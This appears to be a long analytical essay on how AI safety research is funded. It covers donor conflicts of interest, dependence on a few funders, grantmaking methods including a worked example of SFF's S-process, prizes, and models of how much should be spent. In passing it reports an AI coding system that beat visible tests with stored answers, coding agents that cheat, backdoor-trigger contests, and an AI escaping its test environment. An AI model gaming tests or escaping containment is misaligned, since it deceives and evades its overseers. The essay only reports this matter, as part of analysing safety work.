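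Finally, the donors' preferences have to affect what researchers conclude. This can happen even if every group publishes exactly what it finds. If donors support the eight most optimistic of twenty groups, the field will sound more optimistic than before. Transformer describes a related risk of groupthink, since many people who monitor Anthropic already share its employees' outlook. They sometimes share colleagues as well. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic.

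Research groups can protect themselves from direct pressure by refusing some donations, though this doesn't prevent them from sharing the donors' outlook. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rejects money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large developers. When Transformer reported in March 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policies on gifts from developers' employees. Publishing the work helps more in some fields than in others. Any competent reader can check a mathematical proof, whoever paid for it, but an auditor's judgement that a model is safe enough is much harder to check.

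Transformer's reporting makes a better case that researchers could lose public trust than that donors change their results. It gives no example of a donor doing so. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, yet Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares and still get half its budget from people who do. Even if its reports were fair, critics could easily point to that funding as a reason to dismiss them.

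### How four funders handle the conflict

The OpenAI Foundation is the least independent of these funders. Its wealth is tied to OpenAI's value, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its AI resilience programme. OpenAI says the foundation plans to support independent testing of AI models. If a tester it paid found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, the foundation's assets could lose value. But a long-term owner has some reason to want faults found early, since a disaster would cost it more than an embarrassing test result. The foundation would still be easier to trust if someone with no stake in OpenAI chose the testers.

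Anthropic's many shareholders are harder to judge as a group, since one employee might fund METR's critics and another might fund malaria nets. Karnofsky has argued for approaches that get companies to reduce more risks without slowing them down, and critics quoted by Transformer see motivated reasoning in this. If most shareholders agreed with Karnofsky, they would give more money to research compatible with rapid development than to proposals to stop it. They might hold that view because they own shares, or they might have joined Anthropic because they already held it.

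Coefficient has tried to remove one conflict of interest, which comes from its occasional investments in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. For example, if it kept shares in a company that sells safety tests to AI developers, it would profit from a law that required such tests while funding groups that campaign for one. In October 2026 it announced that by default it would immediately donate any shares it received to the Against Malaria Foundation, so any profit would pay for bed nets. The charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent.

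The practice doesn't cover what Coefficient's donors own. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company Meta now trains AI models, and Anthropic shareholders may soon give through Coefficient too. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives, but Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

Astralis has gone further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties that are active in AI policy. According to Manifund, it has well over a dozen donors, and none of them dominates. If Astralis reaches its target of about $100 million this year, it will show that a funder can raise a substantial sum under these rules. As Manifund describes them, the rules wouldn't stop an outside investor with a large holding of AI shares from donating. They also keep Astralis from accepting money from what may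 soon be the field's largest source.

### Relying on one fortune, or one industry

Funders can also run out of money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, misused customers' money. FTX's charitable foundation ran the Future Fund, whose grantees included AI safety researchers. After the collapse, some nonprofits never received grants they had been promised, and grantees had to return money they had already received.

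When a funder fails, a small research group can lose future income and also have to return money it has already received. If a group spends $2 million a year and one funder provides $1.6 million of it, losing that funder leaves enough for a fifth of its work. If it must also return last year's $1.6 million, which it has already spent on salaries, it will probably close. An organisation with five equal funders would lose only a fifth of its income if one failed, and could plausibly repay a single grant.

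A crash in AI shares would probably be less damaging than FTX's collapse in one respect. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from shares that Anthropic employees had earned legitimately. But a crash could still wipe out future gifts. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. Its value had tripled by November and could fall as quickly.

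*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. An accident bad enough to cause a collapse in an AI company's share price could also shrink the budgets of the people who would investigate it. A crash in share prices might slow AI development and give researchers more time, but they would still need salaries. Nonprofits could protect themselves by keeping larger reserves, and donors could sell some shares early and set the cash aside for future grants.

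The field already depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. By Manifund's count, Coefficient provided about 72% of the 2025 money from the 13 listed funders. Its share would fall to 54% in 2026 if all the funders' plans work out. Counting organisations makes the field look more diverse than it is, because Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main round. He also backs Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking system expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

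A dominant funder can employ specialists and support a new organisation without waiting for several other donors to agree. Berger told Smith that groups such as Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropic support. But if Coefficient's staff wrongly dismissed a line of research, few other funders could afford to support it on a similar scale. Coefficient acknowledged this problem in October 2025, when it asked other donors to make new bets and correct its blind spots. Some journalism about the field also depends on Coefficient, which is the main funder of Transformer. Transformer disclosed this in its article on Anthropic's donors.

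New donors will help with this problem only if they make some of their own funding decisions. Coefficient invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, which is attractive to newly rich engineers with little time to study charities. If most Anthropic donors accept, the field will depend less on Moskovitz's fortune, but a mistake by Coefficient's grantmakers will misdirect even more money.

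## How funders choose what to support

Funders can pay researchers before they do the work or after it succeeds. Most money for AI safety goes out in advance, as grants. Funders choose grantees in four main ways. Some have their own staff investigate candidates, some invite applications, some give individuals budgets to hand out, and some use an algorithm to combine the judgements of several evaluators.

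### Who pays for failure

If a grant-funded project fails, the funder loses the money. A prize shifts that loss to the researchers, who pay for the work themselves and get nothing back unless they win. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a set amount of a product at a set price if anyone makes it. The inventor still bears the risk that the product won't work, but no longer has to worry that nobody will buy it.

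Suppose a research project costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. A funder that gives grants to five such projects spends $5 million and can expect one success. A prize for the same result would have to be at least $5 million, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning $5 million expects to earn $1 million, just enough to cover its costs. Prizes are therefore no cheaper on average, because the funder has to pay more for a success to make up for paying nothing for failures.

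A prize can still be the better choice if researchers know something the funder doesn't. Suppose one team has an early result that raises its chance of success to one in two, but can't convince an outsider. If the prize is $3 million, this team expects to earn $1.5 million and enters. Teams with a one-in-five chance expect only $600,000 and stay away. The funder gets the strongest team without having to identify it. The blogger OscarD makes this argument in *AI safety prizes* (2026) but notes that many researchers can't afford to work for a year on the chance of being paid. Teams competing for a prize also have a reason to hide useful partial results from one another. Funders can reduce both problems by giving small grants at the start, or by paying smaller prizes for partial results that the winners publish.

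OscarD adds that prizes may suit donors who own AI shares, since the shares could more than double in value before a prize has to be paid, though they could also crash. Researchers who remember FTX's unpaid grants may want to see the prize money in a separate account before they start work.

### Investigation by staff

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research. A staff member investigates a proposal, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

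The $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads the organisation, which plans to use AI to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. The grant is slightly larger than the $157 million that Coefficient reported for all technical AI safety work in 2025.

According to Resolution, Coefficient promised a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs. If Resolution struggles to recruit, Coefficient can keep some of the money for other projects. But these conditions concern the organisation's size, so Resolution could meet them and still learn little. A condition based on results would be hard to write, partly because Resolution would also count finding evidence that alignment is hard as progress.

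Six weeks is a short time to examine a plan of this size. But Coefficient thinks AI could transform society within the next few years. If so, a year of careful checking might use up much of the time available for the research. Investigators can move quickly when they already know the people involved and their work.

Funders are less likely to find people they don't know. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking. Manifund reports that Astralis takes no unsolicited requests and that Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals. Large funders may therefore never hear of a capable researcher who has no contacts in the field.

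### Open calls

In an open call, a funder invites anyone to apply. EA Funds, a charity that runs several grantmaking funds, argues that open calls turn up projects no funder would have thought to request.

Grant applications take time to write and read. When the website grantmaking.ai offered $1 million this year, it received 581 applications and funded 33. If each took a day to write, applicants spent about two and a half working years in total, almost all of it on applications that weren't funded. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, saves time by using a form that takes about 15 minutes for grants of up to $20,000. It decides in five days on average. By November 2026, the grants BlueDot counts publicly totaled $9.15 million, or about $7,200 per grant.

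AI has made grant applications easier to write and harder to judge. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, the fund's first round drew more than 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million, and it made eight grants worth $132,000. Max Harms, who manages the fund, writes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that obviously AI-written text counts against an applicant because it often hides a shallow understanding. He admits that this hurts brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing proposal. An applicant's past work is better evidence, but relying on it favours people the field already knows, which reduces the benefit of an open call.

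The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of the main places where an unknown researcher could ask for a small grant. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000 and totaling just under $35 million. It closed in August 2026 because its managers, most of whom made grants part-time, thought they could do more good in other jobs, not because it had run out of money. *Closing the LTFF* also describes legal difficulties. Many of the grants that most excited the managers went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to politics, and these created the most risk for the charity that housed the fund.

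The managers are distributing about $2.8 million of the remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Another roughly $0.9 million went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and takes applications at any time. It hadn't published any grants by November, so it's too early to tell whether small applicants have lost much.

### Regranting

A regranting programme gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to hand out as they see fit. Regrantors usually have other jobs in the field and hear about projects before a foundation does. Manifund (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million through its website in 2025. It argues that a person's first $100,000 of grants will often be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because most people know of a few excellent opportunities but not hundreds.

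In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside AI models during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regranting programme has cost in total.

The case shows that a few people with small budgets can spot a promising group early. The calculation is less convincing, because it measures success by how much money a later funder gave. If Coefficient overestimated Resolution, Manifund's estimate is too high by the same proportion. Manifund also chose Timaeus as its example in hindsight, from several years of grants, although it argues that one such success can justify many failures.

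Regrants also differ in their counterfactual impact, meaning what a grant achieves that would not have happened without it. Timaeus had no earlier funding, so its regrants may well have been decisive. Manifund is less excited about the $335,000 that its regrantors gave Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies. They are well placed to judge technical research, but a foundation might hesitate to let them choose who gets funded to investigate those companies.

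### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses grants using several evaluators and an algorithm, a method it calls the S-process. The "S" stands for simulation, because the funder can simulate how the grants would change if it trusted one evaluator more and another less. The process has seven main steps.

1. An applicant asks for a speculation grant, a quick payment from one of about 40 people who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away. Getting one guarantees the applicant a place in the next round.
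2. The funders choose between four and twelve evaluators to read the applications.
3. For each applicant, an evaluator estimates how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the applicant could use before another dollar did no good, and how quickly the value falls in between. These estimates form a curve.
4. The evaluators discuss their estimates and revise them.
5. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much it values letting each of them direct the first dollar, the millionth dollar and so on.
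6. The algorithm divides the budget between the evaluators and hands it out in small amounts. Each amount goes to the applicant for whom the next dollar has the highest value on that evaluator's curves.
7. The funders make final adjustments. They "always have final say", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

Suppose a single evaluator has $3 million to divide among three applicants. The evaluator scores the value of each additional dollar on an arbitrary scale and assumes that this value falls in a straight line as an applicant receives more money.

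| Applicant | Value of the first dollar | Amount at which more money does no good | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability team | 10 | $2 million | $1 million |
| Theory group | 8 | $4 million | $1.5 million |
| Training course | 6 | $3 million | $0.5 million |

Once an applicant has received *x* million dollars, its next dollar is worth 10 − 5*x* at the interpretability team, 8 − 2*x* at the theory group and 6 − 2*x* at the training course. The first $400,000 goes to the interpretability team, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 8. The algorithm then divides money between that team and the theory group until the next dollar is worth 6 at both. At that point the team has $800,000 and the theory group has $1 million. All three applicants share the last $1.2 million. When the money runs out, the next dollar is worth 5 everywhere, so moving money from one applicant to another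 would not increase the total value.

The theory group gets the largest award even though the evaluator ranked the interpretability team higher, because the theory group can use more money before the value of each extra dollar falls. The algorithm's awards score 20 million points when the value of every dollar is added up. If the funder had given the interpretability team all the money it could use and the theory group the rest, the total would have been 17 million. But giving each applicant $1 million would have scored 19.5 million, and an evaluator's guesses could easily be wrong by more than that 0.5 million difference.

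Having several evaluators changes the allocation more. Suppose the funder lets a second evaluator allocate $1 million of the budget, and that evaluator thinks only the training course is worth supporting. The course now gets at least $1 million, twice as much as before, although the first evaluator still ranks it last. An applicant therefore doesn't need broad support if one evaluator with enough money is enthusiastic.

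The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve evaluators in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety nonprofit. The three Freedom evaluators recommended $1,561,000 of this, the six Main evaluators $46,000 and the Fairness evaluators nothing.

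SFF also creates an artificial evaluator by averaging everyone's curves. This helps applicants that many people like but few would put first. For example, FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the averaged evaluator.

Because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the evaluators' curves, it can rerun the algorithm with a larger budget. In its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the forecasting website Metaculus would get $90,000 of an extra $5 million, but only $100,000 of an extra $15 million. METR's amount would rise from $220,000 to $1.21 million. A new donor could conclude that the evaluators thought METR could use far more money, while Metaculus would soon have enough.

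### Complaints about the 2026 round

SFF recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants in its main 2026 round, far more than the $14 million to $28 million it had expected. The Freedom evaluators recommended $31.22 million, compared with the $2 million to $4 million SFF had expected from them. SFF's estimates would have been little help to an applicant trying to guess its chances.

Most of the complaints were about decisions people made outside the algorithm. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, refused to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions".

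The company asked nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants that it thought might do harm. It first told evaluators that this panel would vote and could veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls that a miscommunication and says the panel only gives advice. The company shares how many members supported or opposed a grant, but not which ones.

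Some check of this kind is useful, because otherwise one enthusiastic evaluator can fund a project that the others consider dangerous. But the company chose the panel from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. At least three of the four named members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received funding recommendations in 2025. Panel members may know an applicant's work well, but they may also compete with the applicant for money. Secrecy lets them speak freely, but it also makes it harder for an applicant to answer an unfair objection.

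Lightcone Commons uses a redesigned version of the S-process and hopes to run a round every month. It also lets several funders share the cost of a grant they all want to make. Faster rounds would reduce delays, but someone would still have to decide which grants are too risky or too legally difficult to pay.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

The best-known purchase commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills many young children in poor countries. Drug companies had little reason to build factories to supply people who couldn't pay much. To give them more reason, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 toward buying the vaccine.

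Companies that joined the scheme agreed to supply vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the donors paid an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses. They paid nothing to a company that delivered no vaccine. A company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much it promised to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million.

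The scheme helped get the vaccine to well over 100 million children, but it's weaker evidence that purchase commitments lead to new discoveries. One pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and better versions were nearly finished. The donors mostly paid for factories and low prices. They also knew what they were buying, because regulators could test whether a vaccine worked and count the doses.

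Some AI safety hardware might fit this model. OscarD suggests a commitment to buy devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train them. The donors could specify a price, a quantity and a test, such as whether a team of experts could still train a model on the protected chips. A company would then know it had a customer before spending money on engineering.

### Can a judge recognise a solution?

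Alignment is harder to specify. Suppose a donor had offered a prize for an AI system that could write a C compiler, and had chosen the winner using the visible tests from the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Codex's table of stored answers would have beaten its genuine compiler. Hidden tests would have exposed the cheating, but no one has hidden tests that would show whether a system more capable than its overseers will behave well in situations they haven't foreseen.

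Narrower problems can have clear answers. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a hidden trigger planted in a model, and whoever planted it could check an entry at once. OscarD proposes a similar contest in which researchers use a weak model to catch harmful actions by a stronger one, within a fixed compute budget. Mathematical results are also easy to check now that computers can verify proofs, but an expert would still have to judge whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real AI systems. A correct proof about the wrong kind of system might not help.

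A funder could instead ask experts to choose the best work without setting an exact test. AI Alignment Awards tried this with two contests, one on corrigibility and one on systems that learn the wrong goal from their training. It offered up to $100,000 for exceptional entries but warned that most prizes would be much smaller. It received 118 entries and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The judges could evidently rank the entries, but they considered none worth the top prize.

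The Corrigibility Research Fund awards some of its prizes for work already done, without requiring an application. It had awarded $75,000 this way by the end of September 2026 and hoped to add more than $60,000 in December. According to Harms in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), the fund does this because a finished paper is easier to judge than a proposal, researchers don't lose time writing applications, and the chance of a prize may draw more people into the subject. The fund also offers ordinary grants, so that a researcher can afford to start a project and then win a prize if it goes well.

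These prizes can affect what researchers do only if researchers expect the judge to notice and recognise good work. Harms, who makes nearly all the fund's decisions, has been unusually open about how hard that is. While reviewing grant applications, Harms came across a 2025 paper on corrigibility by Rubi Hudson, found it very impressive, and was embarrassed to have missed it when it came out.

Harms also had Anthropic's Claude evaluate 93 of the grant applications separately. They gave the same rating 73% of the time, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with Harms at least as often, since Harms had rated about 75% of all applications "not promising". In about a fifth of cases, one of them found an application promising and the other didn't. After a second look at these, Harms usually agreed with Claude. Finished research should be easier to judge than proposals, but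 an expert who changes so many verdicts on a second reading could easily overlook a good paper, and Harms thinks that even specialists in corrigibility are confused about the basics.

SFF's largest prize avoids this problem by rewarding an action instead of an idea. It offers $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which AI developers help check one another's security under independent supervision. The inspectors would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as an AI system escaping from its test environment. Jaan Tallinn has promised $5 million, plus one dollar for every two that other funders give, up to another $5 million. The prize would reach its maximum if others gave $10 million.

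A judge can easily confirm that an inspection took place and that the supervisors were independent. It's harder to tell whether the inspectors saw everything important, and two developers could satisfy loose rules with a superficial inspection. SFF offers to vet plans in advance, which should improve the quality of inspections, and will consider grants towards their upfront cost. The money could be enough for developers that already want to cooperate but haven't got round to organising it. It is unlikely to persuade an unwilling company worth $1.5 trillion to show a competitor its security weaknesses.

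## How much money the field can use, and how much would be justified

Spending a hundred times what donors now give to AI safety could be worthwhile, depending on how large the danger is and how much the money would reduce it. But researchers might not be able to use that much this year, because the amount the field can spend well depends on how quickly it can find people, projects and computers.

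### What it is worth paying to avoid a catastrophe

When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies that figure to the risk that AI kills everyone. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over ten to twenty years, that $100,000 is roughly 5–10% of income a year. This calculation counts only people alive today.

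In Jones's model, one typical person divides a decade's income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of the decade, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it does no more good than another dollar of consumption, which happens when

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk that remains. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so valuing a life at $10 million gives a *v* of about 180. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, and the person should spend a little under 1.8% of income.

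For the full results, Jones assumes that no amount of spending can remove more than half of a 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable part, and a second year's GDP removes half of the remainder. On these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
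|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Future people count too, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

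The recommended share is highest when money is moderately effective, because spending isn't worthwhile if it achieves little, and less is needed if it achieves a lot. The recommended share is zero if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, or if the starting risk is 0.1%.

Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones runs the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The starting risk varies from 0% to 2%, the share of it that can be removed from none to all, and the share of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from none to 99%. The average recommended spending is 8.1% of GDP. The recommendation is at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third.

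Wide ranges show how much the answer depends on effectiveness, but they aren't evidence of how effective the spending is. By drawing evenly from 0% to 99%, Jones in effect assumes that money typically works fairly well. The 8.1% figure averages amounts that would each be right if the government knew which run resembled the real world, so it isn't the right amount for a government that doesn't know.

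### A problem with the headline figures

The baseline recommendation also fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The reason seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats a decade as one period, so a life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 periods of consumption, but the equations use 180. Correcting this cuts the 1.8% in the short calculation to about 0.2%. In the baseline case, the first dollar spent on safety would then bring about 40 cents of benefit, so recommended spending would be zero. Most of the random runs would also give zero. If the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed, recommended spending would be at most roughly 2% of GDP, however effective the spending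 is.

The original value-of-life arithmetic doesn't have this problem, and it can still justify very large sums. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. The $1.85 billion that the main outside funders may give in 2026 comes to about $5 per American, which would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by at least one in two million.

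Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times that $1.85 billion. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". This is probably true, because the first few billion dollars would need to achieve very little to pay for themselves, though it is much less clear that the hundredth billion would. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to the distant future.

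Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, uses Jones's result to argue that spending is more than a thousand times too low ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). But Jones's model assumes that money can buy risk reduction as easily in the first year as in the tenth. It leaves out hiring, training and any limit on the number of good projects, so it can't be used to work out how much a donor should give this year. Jones ends with the open question of whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

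### How fast the field can grow

A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can use well in a given period. Spending can raise it, but this takes time. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, under its old name, gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Its first group had five fellows. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive as saying that MATS now takes around 100 at a time, and that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Even $50 million couldn't have created today's MATS in 2019, because most of the mentors weren't available yet.

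Coefficient Giving favours spending quickly partly because organisations need time to hire and plan, so it considers money today more valuable than the same amount in two years. It also expects many new donors. Pollard reports an estimate that the success of American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving for all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would double what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

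### Too few grantmakers?

The shortage of staff time extends beyond Coefficient. Hazell, who used to make grants there, estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full-time, but spent just 20 minutes on the estimate. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient turn down proposals that were probably good enough, or leave them waiting, because nobody had time to examine them.

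Muehlhauser (2026), who leads a team at Coefficient, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, Muehlhauser says, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

Muehlhauser and Hazell were both trying to recruit grantmakers, and several readers doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. One, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million well and asked why Coefficient hadn't funded them. Muehlhauser replied that such groups might want to depend less on Coefficient, might be waiting for a review, or might use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Of these reasons, only the wait for a review comes from a shortage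 of grantmakers' time.

Another reader calculated that there were only about 28 people working in AI safety for every grantmaker, which seemed few enough to keep track of. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the most time-consuming work is starting new organisations. Coefficient's staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help with the first hires, so the number of people already in the field is a poor measure of their workload.

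Muehlhauser says that graduates often do well as grantmakers, but that Coefficient can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers. According to Manifund, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, a month after the organization said it was "hiring aggressively". It may have filled its vacancies, or it may have lacked the managers to take on more staff.

### Plenty of applicants, few supervisors

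Coefficient also says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A Coefficient grantmaker thinks this misses many academics and company employees. Even so, funding seems to be growing faster than the workforce. McAleese's count of technical staff doubled in three years, while Coefficient's annual commitments are on course to rise sixfold in two years.

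Many more people want to join the field than it accepts. The Anthropic Fellows programme took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. An acceptance rate below 2% could mean that a programme lacks money for more places, lacks supervisors, or receives few suitable applications.

Figures from MATS help to separate these explanations. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) covers 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme. Automated screening and scoring left 804 for the mentors to consider, and the mentors ranked only 189. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list. With more money but the same rankings, MATS could therefore have made at most 50% more offers, though more mentors might have found more people worth taking.

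John Teichman of MATS found the same shortage in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations struggled to find senior researchers who could supervise others, even when they had funding. They therefore mostly hired people who needed little help, which made it harder for beginners to become senior researchers. The study is based on the impressions of a small group, and MATS has an interest in the conclusion because it trains researchers. But the explanation fits MATS's admissions figures well.

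The number of senior researchers limits how many juniors a group can usefully hire. Suppose a group has ten senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It can employ 40 people, for perhaps $16 million a year. If a donor gave it another $8 million, it could hire 20 more juniors, but nobody would have time to check their work. It would do better to spend the money on a few more senior researchers, if it could find them, or on compute.

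### Pay, compute and ideas

Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger salary and compute budgets. Higher pay might attract skilled people from AI companies, where shares have made many employees rich, but it adds no researchers if the same people would have taken the job anyway. Suppose a nonprofit with 50 staff raises everyone's pay by $100,000 and recruits five more people as a result. The raises for existing staff cost $5 million, so each recruit effectively costs $1 million on top of a salary. If the recruits came from a developer's safety team, the field has gained fewer than five researchers, and possibly none.

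Buying compute is easier than hiring people. For autumn 2026, MATS offered its fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 for compute. By winter 2027, it will pay $6,400 to live on and up to $16,000 for compute on technical projects, so a fellow's compute may cost two and a half times as much as their stipend.

A developer that gives more compute to safety has to take it from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In one invented scenario, moving compute from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. Most of the extra safety work should come early, because knowledge gained early makes every later stage less dangerous. Gan's percentages aren't forecasts, but the point about timing also applies to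 donors. Delayed funding can leave later stages more dangerous, even if all the money eventually reaches good projects.

AI could let funders get research done with fewer people. Claude already leads a good part of Anthropic's own research. If AI systems can run alignment experiments reliably, donors could buy more research by paying for compute, but someone would still have to choose the experiments and check that the results mean what they seem to. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers got much more out of AI agents than beginners, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. AI might therefore worsen the shortage of senior researchers before easing it.

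Organisations told Teichman they mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on existing research programmes, which suggests they had plenty of ideas to work through. Most of the technical organisations expected people who invent new research programmes to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Muehlhauser sees a similar shortage of people to start new organisations. Coefficient has a list of dozens that it thinks should exist, including more outside auditors and a credible scorecard of AI companies, but too few good founders have applied.

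Money still limits some of this work. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that new wealth will reach the field slowly and unevenly. It also argues that small donors can act before that wealth arrives and support projects that the largest funders won't. A small theory group that Coefficient has turned down may still need money, even while Coefficient itself is short of staff.

### Whether a donation adds anything

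Even when a group uses a grant well, the grant's counterfactual impact may be small, because someone else might have paid for the same work. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a group that Coefficient was about to give the same amount. The group ends up with the same budget, and Coefficient has $1 million left for something else. The donation's effect then depends on whether Coefficient funds its next-best project or leaves the money unspent until its staff have time to grant it.

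A donor can achieve more by supporting groups that Coefficient Giving can't fund or doesn't want to fund alone. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that Coefficient can usually offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, funded. Coefficient wants to attract those donors, so its estimate may be too high. But such projects plausibly exist, since some grantees want to rely less on Coefficient and money from other sources is scarcer.

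Donations can also replace money from AI companies, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million finding out why its coding agents cheat. A foundation then pays a university $10 million to study the same problem, and the developer cancels its project. The same amount of research takes place, and the developer's shareholders are $10 million better off. The donation still helps if the university publishes results that the developer would have kept secret.

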